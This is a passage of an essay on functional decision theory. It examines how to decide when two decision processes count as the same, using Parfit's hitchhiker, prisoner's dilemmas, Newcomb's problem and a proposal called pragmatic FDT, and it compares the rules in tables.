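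The essay also discusses Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a man is dying of thirst in the desert and a driver will take him to town only if she thinks he will pay her when they arrive. According to the essay, FDT recommends paying. One reader objected that a human driver does not run the hitchhiker's algorithm, or anything close to it. She reads his face, the reader argued, and her accuracy, however high, is not what matters in FDT. Someone replied that the driver may be good at predicting a human who is trying to follow FDT, even if she could not predict the ideal version of the theory.

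That reply does not quite meet the objection, because it is still about the driver's accuracy. Whether the hitchhiker should pay depends on the level of description. If running the same function means going through the same steps, the driver does not run the hitchhiker's, and a hitchhiker who follows FDT should keep his money once he reaches town. If it is enough for her to predict accurately what he would do on arrival, based on how he makes such decisions, he should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares take a generous view of predictors and would presumably choose the second description. But the reader's objection shows that people who know the theory well can still disagree about its advice in one of its standard cases.

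*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, and presents this as a less strange way to reach FDT's advice. It acknowledges in a note that an agent who faces someone similar but not identical to her must still work out correctly what would follow from each commitment, but sets this aside as a separate issue. This is the main issue for Ann, because she might gladly commit to cooperating with everyone whose choice depends on hers and still not know whether that includes Ben.

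### Whether some indeterminacy is tolerable

A defender of FDT could accept that the level is partly subjective but deny that this is a disaster, as Demski does in his comments on MacAskill's draft. Many decision theorists already accept that an agent's prior, the probabilities she starts with before considering the evidence, is subjective. Two reasonable people can start with different priors and so get different advice from the same theory. Judgements about what would follow from a different output of one's decision function might be subjective in the same way. But Demski adds that more indeterminacy is still worse than less, so the indeterminacy that already exists is no reason to welcome more.

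The comparison with priors only partly helps FDT. Evidence often brings people with different priors closer together. If Ann and Mia disagree about whether a coin is fair, they can toss it a thousand times, but watching Ben for longer would not settle which description of him Ann should use. An agent also cannot adopt a prior just because she would be better off if it were true. If subjective levels are to be as defensible as subjective priors, she should not be able to pick a level for its payoff. At the least, her view of whether Ben's choice varies with hers should stay the same when the prizes change, unless the change affects how one of them decides.

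Demski also says that FDT is vague partly by design, because its founders meant the name to cover a family of theories. He prefers to illustrate the main ideas with updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior. UDT is well defined for games with one player, where a policy assigns an act to each state of information the player might be in. Two moments therefore call for the same decision when she has the same information at both. Demski acknowledges that this does not cover games with several players, or uncertainty about logical facts. In those cases, Ann has to decide whether another person's reasoning counts as her own.

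Demski also accepts FDT's need for facts about algorithms because he needs such facts elsewhere. If whether an animal suffers depends on which computations its brain performs, there needs to be a fact about which ones it performs. This won't persuade anyone who rejects that view of the mind. Even people who accept it might need two different levels of abstraction, because the details that determine whether a creature is in pain may differ from those that determine how it plays a prisoner's dilemma. Demski agrees with MacAskill that a satisfactory account must not imply that every process runs a great many algorithms at once, and he regards this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

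### Supposing that one is a certain kind of agent

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. He suggests that she could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." This might seem to do without talk of algorithms altogether. Like Kocurek's looser reading of "the agent's decision function", it also avoids supposing anything impossible.

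Supposing that one is a certain kind of agent works well for many predictors. If Ann supposes that she is the kind who takes one box, she can also suppose that a predictor who studied her noticed this and filled the opaque box. She does not need to ask whether the predictor ran her algorithm, because the predictor studied Ann herself.

The question of level returns when Ann plays against Mia, who has never met her. Supposing that Ann is the kind of agent who cooperates implies nothing about Mia unless Mia is the same kind of agent, and Ann has to decide what "kind" covers. If it covers only agents with a brain exactly like hers, Mia is excluded and Ann should defect, but Mia is included if it covers agents who compare the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Even then, Ann must suppose that everyone of this kind would be different, not only that she would belong to another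 kind. Schwarz's wording removes the impossible supposition, but Ann must still decide which agents count as the same kind.

Schwarz's example against FDT shows how much can depend on where that line is drawn. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make his life miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them. If he supposes only that *he* is the kind of person who remains childless, his father's choice stays the same, and he can remain childless without supposing that he was never born. But if "kind" includes everyone who reasons as he does, he must also suppose that his father remained childless.

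The example also depends on what counts as the same problem. The father lived decades earlier, with a different partner and a different income. If those details are part of the problem, he and his son received different inputs, and a function can return a different answer for each.

Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output for one problem may hold its outputs for other problems fixed. If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because a different act has advantages in a different problem. In a constructed example, Ann plays one prisoner's dilemma against a stranger who will cooperate whatever she does, and then two against an exact copy of herself. If she treats the games against the stranger and the copy as separate problems, she should defect against the stranger and cooperate with the copy, for a total of 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. If she describes all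 three as "symmetric games", she must give the same answer in each. Cooperating every time is worth 9 and defecting every time is worth 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, so she cooperates with the stranger too. She ends up with 2 less because the coarser description ignores a difference between her opponents that she already knows about.

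## Proposed rules for fixing the level

Ann lost 2 across the three symmetric games because she used too coarse a description. Too fine a description would also make her lose, because she would defect against people who reason much as she does. A rule for fixing the level should prevent both mistakes without letting her pick whichever level gives her the highest payoff.

Ann could follow a simple rule and use the finest level at which the two processes match, the level the other party responds to, the coarsest level that keeps every difference in her payoffs, or the level with the simplest map between the processes. Pragmatic FDT, a variant of functional decision theory (FDT), uses a procedure for finding matches instead of a fixed level.

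### The finest level at which the processes match

Under the first rule, Ann starts by comparing physical states and moves to coarser levels until she finds one at which she and the other player match. An exact copy matches her immediately. The same program on another machine matches at the level of program text. Mia, who sorts the payoffs that Ann subtracts, matches at a level that records only which payoff is larger.

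This search doesn't use Ann's payoffs, so she can't choose a level to raise them. She also loses little by stopping at the first match, since agreement at a fine level is rarely accidental and usually holds at coarser levels too.

But if Ann keeps moving to coarser levels, she will nearly always find a match. She and Ben use different methods but have made the same choices in every symmetric game they have played. She therefore stops at the level of choices, supposes that his choice will change with hers, and cooperates. She gets 3 when she could have had 5. To avoid this, she needs to limit how coarse a match may be, which is the same problem she started with.

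The rule can also go wrong with identical agents. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical, deterministic agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone who did not volunteer gets $1 million. When the agents all observe the same things, they all act alike. Either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none do and they all get $0, so nobody should volunteer.

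In a second version, each agent also sees her own serial number, from 1 to 1,000. The agents could now follow a policy such as "volunteer only if your number is 1". One agent would lose $1 and the other 999 would get $1 million each, for an average of about $999,000.

Agent 17 must choose whether to compare her run of the program with agent 18's or to compare their programs. The runs match only if she leaves the serial numbers out of the description. At that level all 1,000 agents must act alike, and nobody volunteers. The programs match character for character, so the agents share a policy that can give different answers for different serial numbers. The rule does not determine whether a serial number is part of a decision process or an input to it.

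According to loops, an FDT agent who chooses only her output for her own number would treat the others as independent and never volunteer. Agents who choose whole policies do better, but they face a tie between equally good policies, and FDT's founders did not specify how to break it.

### What the other party responds to

Soares describes a predictor, Omicron, who cannot foresee what someone will draw but can easily foresee whether she will take one box. Omicron can treat two people who would draw different pictures as interchangeable if they would make the same choice about the boxes. This suggests that Ann should use the predictor's level of abstraction.

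Let g(x) be the prediction that a given predictor makes about an agent with decision process x. Two processes x and y count as the same for that predictor if

g(x) = g(y).

This level ignores Ann's moods if they make no difference to what Omicron predicts. Another predictor might fill the opaque box only for people who calculate their answers. The subtracting program and the table program would count as different for her, even though they always make the same choice. An experimenter could discover such differences by showing the predictor many agents and recording her predictions. This answers MacAskill's worry about interpretation well, because what a predictor responds to is a fact about her.

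Ann still has to check whether her decision could change the feature that the predictor responds to. If that feature is her nationality, her decision cannot change it, so she should take both boxes.

The rule is harder to apply to a partner who has never examined Ann. On a narrow reading, such a partner does not respond to anything about her, and Ann should defect even against an exact copy of herself in another room. On a wider reading, Ann looks at which considerations would change the partner's choice. She and Mia match because both respond to the comparison of payoffs. Ben responds only to the symmetry of the game, so Ann treats his choice as fixed and defects.

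The wider reading leads to sensible advice in these cases, but it relies on testing how people reach their choices, for example with the interchange interventions described earlier, which is much harder than watching a predictor's forecasts.

Neither reading helps much when both parties respond to each other. Suppose Ann cooperates exactly when she expects Mia to, and Mia cooperates exactly when she expects Ann to. Ann has to know what Mia responds to before she can fix a level, but Mia is responding to Ann's conclusion. This arrangement is consistent with both cooperating or both defecting. A theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate despite a similar circularity, but two people usually have no such guarantee.

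### Keeping only what affects the payoffs

Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, propose a way to simplify a causal model according to someone's interests. They illustrate it with a person who can smoke Marlboros, another brand or nothing, and whose choice affects when she dies. The expected utilities below follow from the values Kinney and Watson assign to each combination of choice and age at death.

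| | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 1,947 |

An earlier method merges causes that give every effect the same probability, and merges effects that are equally likely under every cause. It keeps the two kinds of smoking separate because they give the effects slightly different probabilities. It also merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later, since the two are equally likely under each cause. Kinney and Watson consider both results mistaken for practical purposes.

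They instead divide causes into those with the highest expected utility and all the others, which groups both kinds of smoking together. They merge two effects only if the agent gets the same utility from either one, whatever she did, so early and late death stay separate.

Ann could extend this idea to levels by using the coarsest description that preserves every difference in what she might get. Blass and colleagues hold that sameness depends on purpose, which supports her because her purpose here is to choose well. The extension would also have prevented her mistake in the three games. Kinney and Watson allow merging only when it does not lower the best expected utility available, and Ann's total fell from 11 to 9 when she treated the stranger and the copy as one kind of opponent.

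The extension is circular, however, when Ann doesn't already know what depends on what. Kinney and Watson simplify a model of one system and take the probability of each effect under each intervention as given. When Ann plays against her copy, she has to decide which intervention to imagine. Defection is best if she imagines setting only her own act, but cooperation is best if she imagines setting the shared output. In both cases the best option goes in one group and the rest in another, so she can't use the grouping to work out which option belongs in which group.

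The same difficulty arises with Ben. Whether he calculates or follows a stored rule matters to Ann's payoff only if it affects what he would do if she defected, and that is what she was trying to find out.

Changes in taste can also change the grouping. If the smoker enjoyed Marlboros enough to add 200 to the utility of each outcome of smoking them, the expected utility of smoking them would rise to 1,972. Smoking Marlboros would then be the best option, and smoking another brand would be grouped with smoking nothing. This is harmless in a summary of her options, because the probabilities stay the same. But it would be absurd if similar groupings determined dependence, because a larger prize for mutual cooperation might then make Ben an instance of Ann's decision function without changing how he decides.

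### The simplest map

Because an elaborate enough map can match almost any two processes, Ann might accept only the simplest map that fits. For the foreign calculator, the simplest map leaves the outputs unchanged, but it doesn't fit. Reversing the sign is nearly as simple and works for every sum. The recoding experiments also give some support to preferring simple maps, because very flexible recodings could match an algorithm to untrained networks that could not perform the task.

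An essay of March 2026, *Operationalizing FDT*, contains a related proposal about logical facts, although it does not offer it as a rule for choosing levels. Let ℓ(A) be the length of the shortest proof of a statement A. Two statements A and B are dependent if

ℓ(A and B) < ℓ(A) + ℓ(B).

Part of one proof can therefore be reused in the other. A proof that Ann's program cooperates would contain nearly everything needed to prove that an exact copy's program does too. The measure would also detect a player who worked through Ann's reasoning and then did the opposite, because the two proofs would still overlap.

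People are often confident of things they cannot prove, so *Operationalizing FDT* proposes extending the measure to less formal arguments. One advantage is that Ann can use it even if she knows both facts. If she relied on correlations between her own degrees of belief, she would first have to imagine forgetting what she knew.

The amount of overlap between two players' proofs can depend on how hard the problem is, even when the connection between the players stays the same. Ann and Mia both need to prove that 3 is larger than 1, which takes very little work. If the payoffs were sums of a thousand prizes, their proofs would share a long calculation, but their choices would be no more closely tied. Any two proofs about a game may also share a statement of its payoffs, so someone has to decide how much overlap is enough.

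Looking for a simple map between choices tends to favor coarse descriptions, because they usually need simpler maps. The map from Ann's "cooperate" to Ben's "cooperate" is very simple and fits every symmetric game they have played, but if Ann relies on it, she again gets 3 instead of 5. Simplicity also depends on notation, since a renaming that is short in one language may need a long definition in another.

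### Pragmatic FDT

Pragmatic FDT, proposed in July 2026, does not require a general definition of when two algorithms are the same. Two processes count as equivalent if someone can construct the equivalence, using a renaming of inputs and outputs of the kind described in the previous section. An agent then decides in four steps:

1. She works out the act recommended by causal decision theory (CDT) and its expected utility. This is her baseline.
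2. She searches for likely matches between her decision process and other parts of the world.
3. For each match, she finds the best policy on the assumption that her choice also sets the matched process. She gives this assumption a probability p. With probability 1 − p, the rest of the world behaves as it does in the baseline.
4. If the best of these policies beats the baseline, she adopts it. Otherwise, she follows CDT.

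The baseline comes from CDT because people broadly agree on what that theory recommends, whereas they still argue about evidential decision theory.

A match can be partial. Two calculators can match on addition even though one may have a key that the other lacks, and jumping on one may have no counterpart in the other. Ann and an exact copy of her match in every thought, but the only match she needs for the prisoner's dilemma is that they will both cooperate or both defect.

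The match must also be usable. Ann must understand how a different policy would affect what she gets, and she must be able to follow that policy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the man might like to appear completely trustworthy while planning not to pay. If he can't, his best available policy may be to become willing to pay by concentrating on his gratitude to the driver. A match is also no use if it leaves the agent no better off than the baseline, as when she plays a stag hunt against a copy and would hunt stag anyway.

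To estimate p, an agent uses ordinary tests, listed here roughly from the cheapest and most certain to the most expensive and least certain:

- An exact copy or faithful simulation hardly needs checking.
- The same code on two machines matches unless something like timing or a hardware fault interferes.
- Different code can perform the same task, as when two chess engines always choose the same move.
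- Two processes may match on only one kind of behaviour. Thermostats from rival firms can both turn on the heating below a set temperature without sharing any circuitry.
- If nobody can look inside the processes, a tester can try varied inputs and search for one that makes them behave differently.
- If someone claims to be a good predictor, a tester can check her record and run randomised trials. These would help expose a predictor who relies on a gene or some other superficial correlation.

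Suppose Ann plays Mia and expects her to defect if there is no match. Ann's baseline is to defect too, which is worth 1. Cooperating gives Ann 3 if the match is real and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is 3p, where p is the probability that the match is real. She should cooperate when p is more than one third.

The baseline gives a worse result if Ann is more optimistic that the other player will cooperate. Let r be the probability that the other player cooperates if there is no match. Defection is worth 1 + 4r under CDT, while cooperation is worth 3p + 3r(1 − p) under step 3. Even if Ann knows she is playing an exact copy, so that p = 1, she compares 3 with 1 + 4r and defects if r is greater than 1/2. Her copy does the same, so each gets 1.

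This happens because the baseline leaves out the match when valuing defection. Ann can fix it by using the same uncertainty for both options, so that defection is worth p + (1 − p)(1 + 4r). The table shows how large p must be before she cooperates.

| Chance that an unmatched player cooperates | Original baseline | Corrected comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Above 33% | Above 33% |
| 25% | Above 56% | Above 38% |
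| 50% | Never cooperates | Above 43% |
| 100% | Never cooperates | Above 50% |

In the last row, Ben cooperates regardless if there is no match. The corrected comparison then gives a threshold of one half, the same as Ann's earlier hedge. The correction would keep pragmatic FDT's main idea while ensuring that an agent cooperates with a known copy, as the theory's author intends.

Pragmatic FDT also sets aside the problem of counterpossibles. *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026) argues that the logical counterfactuals FDT requires do not exist, so nobody can adequately formalise the theory as its founders stated it.

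If this is right, a rule for fixing the level would not be enough to rescue the original theory. Ann might know exactly which processes share her function and still have no meaningful way to suppose a different output. Pragmatic FDT tries to avoid the contradiction by restricting how an agent reasons about each policy, so that she never follows the false supposition far enough to derive it. The paper acknowledges that some cases would still defeat the procedure, such as a predictor who rewards an agent for choosing her second-best option. Step 3 also still has Ann suppose that a policy she may not adopt would determine her copy's choice, so the restriction limits the difficulty but does not fully remove it.

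### Predictors who read nationality, intentions or a simulation

Pragmatic FDT advises taking both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality. If the predictor expects Scots to take one box, a Scot who follows this advice gets $1,001,000. Faking a Scottish accent would help an English player only if the predictor responded to accents.

A perceptive person who reads intentions is a harder case. Pragmatic FDT recommends moderate scepticism towards anyone who claims this ability, and much more towards anyone who claims to see the future. Ann would like to convey that she will take one box if the predictor can tell what she intends, and both if not, but this is difficult to do.

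With the usual prizes, his advice that she should usually take both boxes does not follow from the four steps. Let p now be the probability that the prediction changes with Ann's choice, and suppose that the opaque box is otherwise unaffected by it. Under the corrected comparison, taking one box instead of both is worth an extra

1,000,000p − 1,000 dollars.

Ann should therefore take one box if p is more than 0.1%. To justify taking both, she would have to be almost certain that a perceptive person had failed to read her. The advice is more plausible when the prizes are closer in value. If the opaque box could contain only $1,500, she should take both unless p exceeded two thirds.

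If the predictor fully simulates her, p is close to 1 and she should take one box, unless she can tell whether she is inside the simulation.

### Whether preference decides what is true

To guard against wishful thinking in the search for beneficial matches, Pragmatic FDT separates the value of a match from the probability p that it is real. Ann can use her preferences to choose which matches to investigate, but they should not affect p.

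This separation works only if she investigates carefully. If she examines 20 false matches, each with an independent 5% chance of passing her test, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. If she looks only for evidence that would make a profitable choice sensible, p will be too high, even though she never deliberately adjusts it. She should choose her tests before looking at the results and allow for the number of matches she has tried.

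The original baseline also lets an agent's preferences affect whether she accepts a match. Suppose she expects her exact copy to cooperate and hopes to get 5 by defecting. The match means she will get 1 if she defects, but under the four steps she discards it because its best result is below 5. She therefore ignores a real dependence because it is unfavorable to her. The corrected comparison prevents this by applying p to every option, including the one she would have chosen anyway.

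There also has to be something for p to measure. In the version of Newcomb's problem with a gene, pragmatic FDT requires evidence that the gene would change with the agent's decision. Similar evidence is useful in Ben's case. If all their past games favoured mutual cooperation, a tester could invent a symmetric game that favours mutual defection. Ann would defect, while Ben would follow his rule and cooperate. This is good evidence that he does not respond to her reasons, so she should give the match a low probability.

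The test is still indirect because it changes the game that both players face. Ann has to judge whether the two processes' responses to new problems are a good guide to what she should suppose about this problem. Keeping p separate from her payoffs only makes that judgement more honest.

### How the rules compare

Three cases can test the rules. The first is Ann and Ben. In the second, the predictor reads only nationality. Ann is Scottish and has always taken one box before, and the predictor has always expected her to. The third is an exact copy, which is useful because a rule could do well in the first two cases just by never recognising a match.

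| Rule | Exact copy | Ben | Predictor who reads nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest level that matches | Cooperate | Cooperate | One box |
| What the other party responds to, read widely | Cooperate | Defect | Both boxes |
| Coarsest level that keeps payoff differences | Depends on the causal graph | Depends on the causal graph | Both boxes |
| Simplest map between choices | Cooperate | Cooperate | One box |
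| Overlapping proofs | Cooperate | Defect | Both boxes |
| Pragmatic FDT, with the corrected comparison | Cooperate | Defect | Both boxes |

The finest-match and simplest-map rules both go wrong with Ben and the nationality predictor because they treat a record of agreement as enough. Ann therefore loses 2 against Ben and $1,000 against the predictor. Requiring a map to work for new people would expose the mistake about the predictor, since it would be wrong about an English person who takes one box.

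The payoff rule gives definite advice about nationality only because Ann's decision does not affect it under both FDT and CDT. The proof rule needs a threshold that excludes the overlap between any two proofs about the same game. Even with that threshold, the rule separates Ann from Ben more reliably when her calculation is long.

The rule of responding to the same considerations and pragmatic FDT give the same advice in all three cases, but their advice can differ depending on where Ben's rule came from. Suppose Ben worked through Ann's calculation years ago, stored the answer as a rule, and has not thought about it since. Only the symmetry of the game affects his choice now, so under the first rule Ann should defect. Under pragmatic FDT, Ann could match her reasoning with Ben's old calculation, just as Levinstein and Soares treat an entry in Death's appointment book as depending on the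 victim's decision function. She should then cooperate if she is more than 50% confident both that she is now doing the same calculation and that Ben's rule would have been different had that calculation come out differently.
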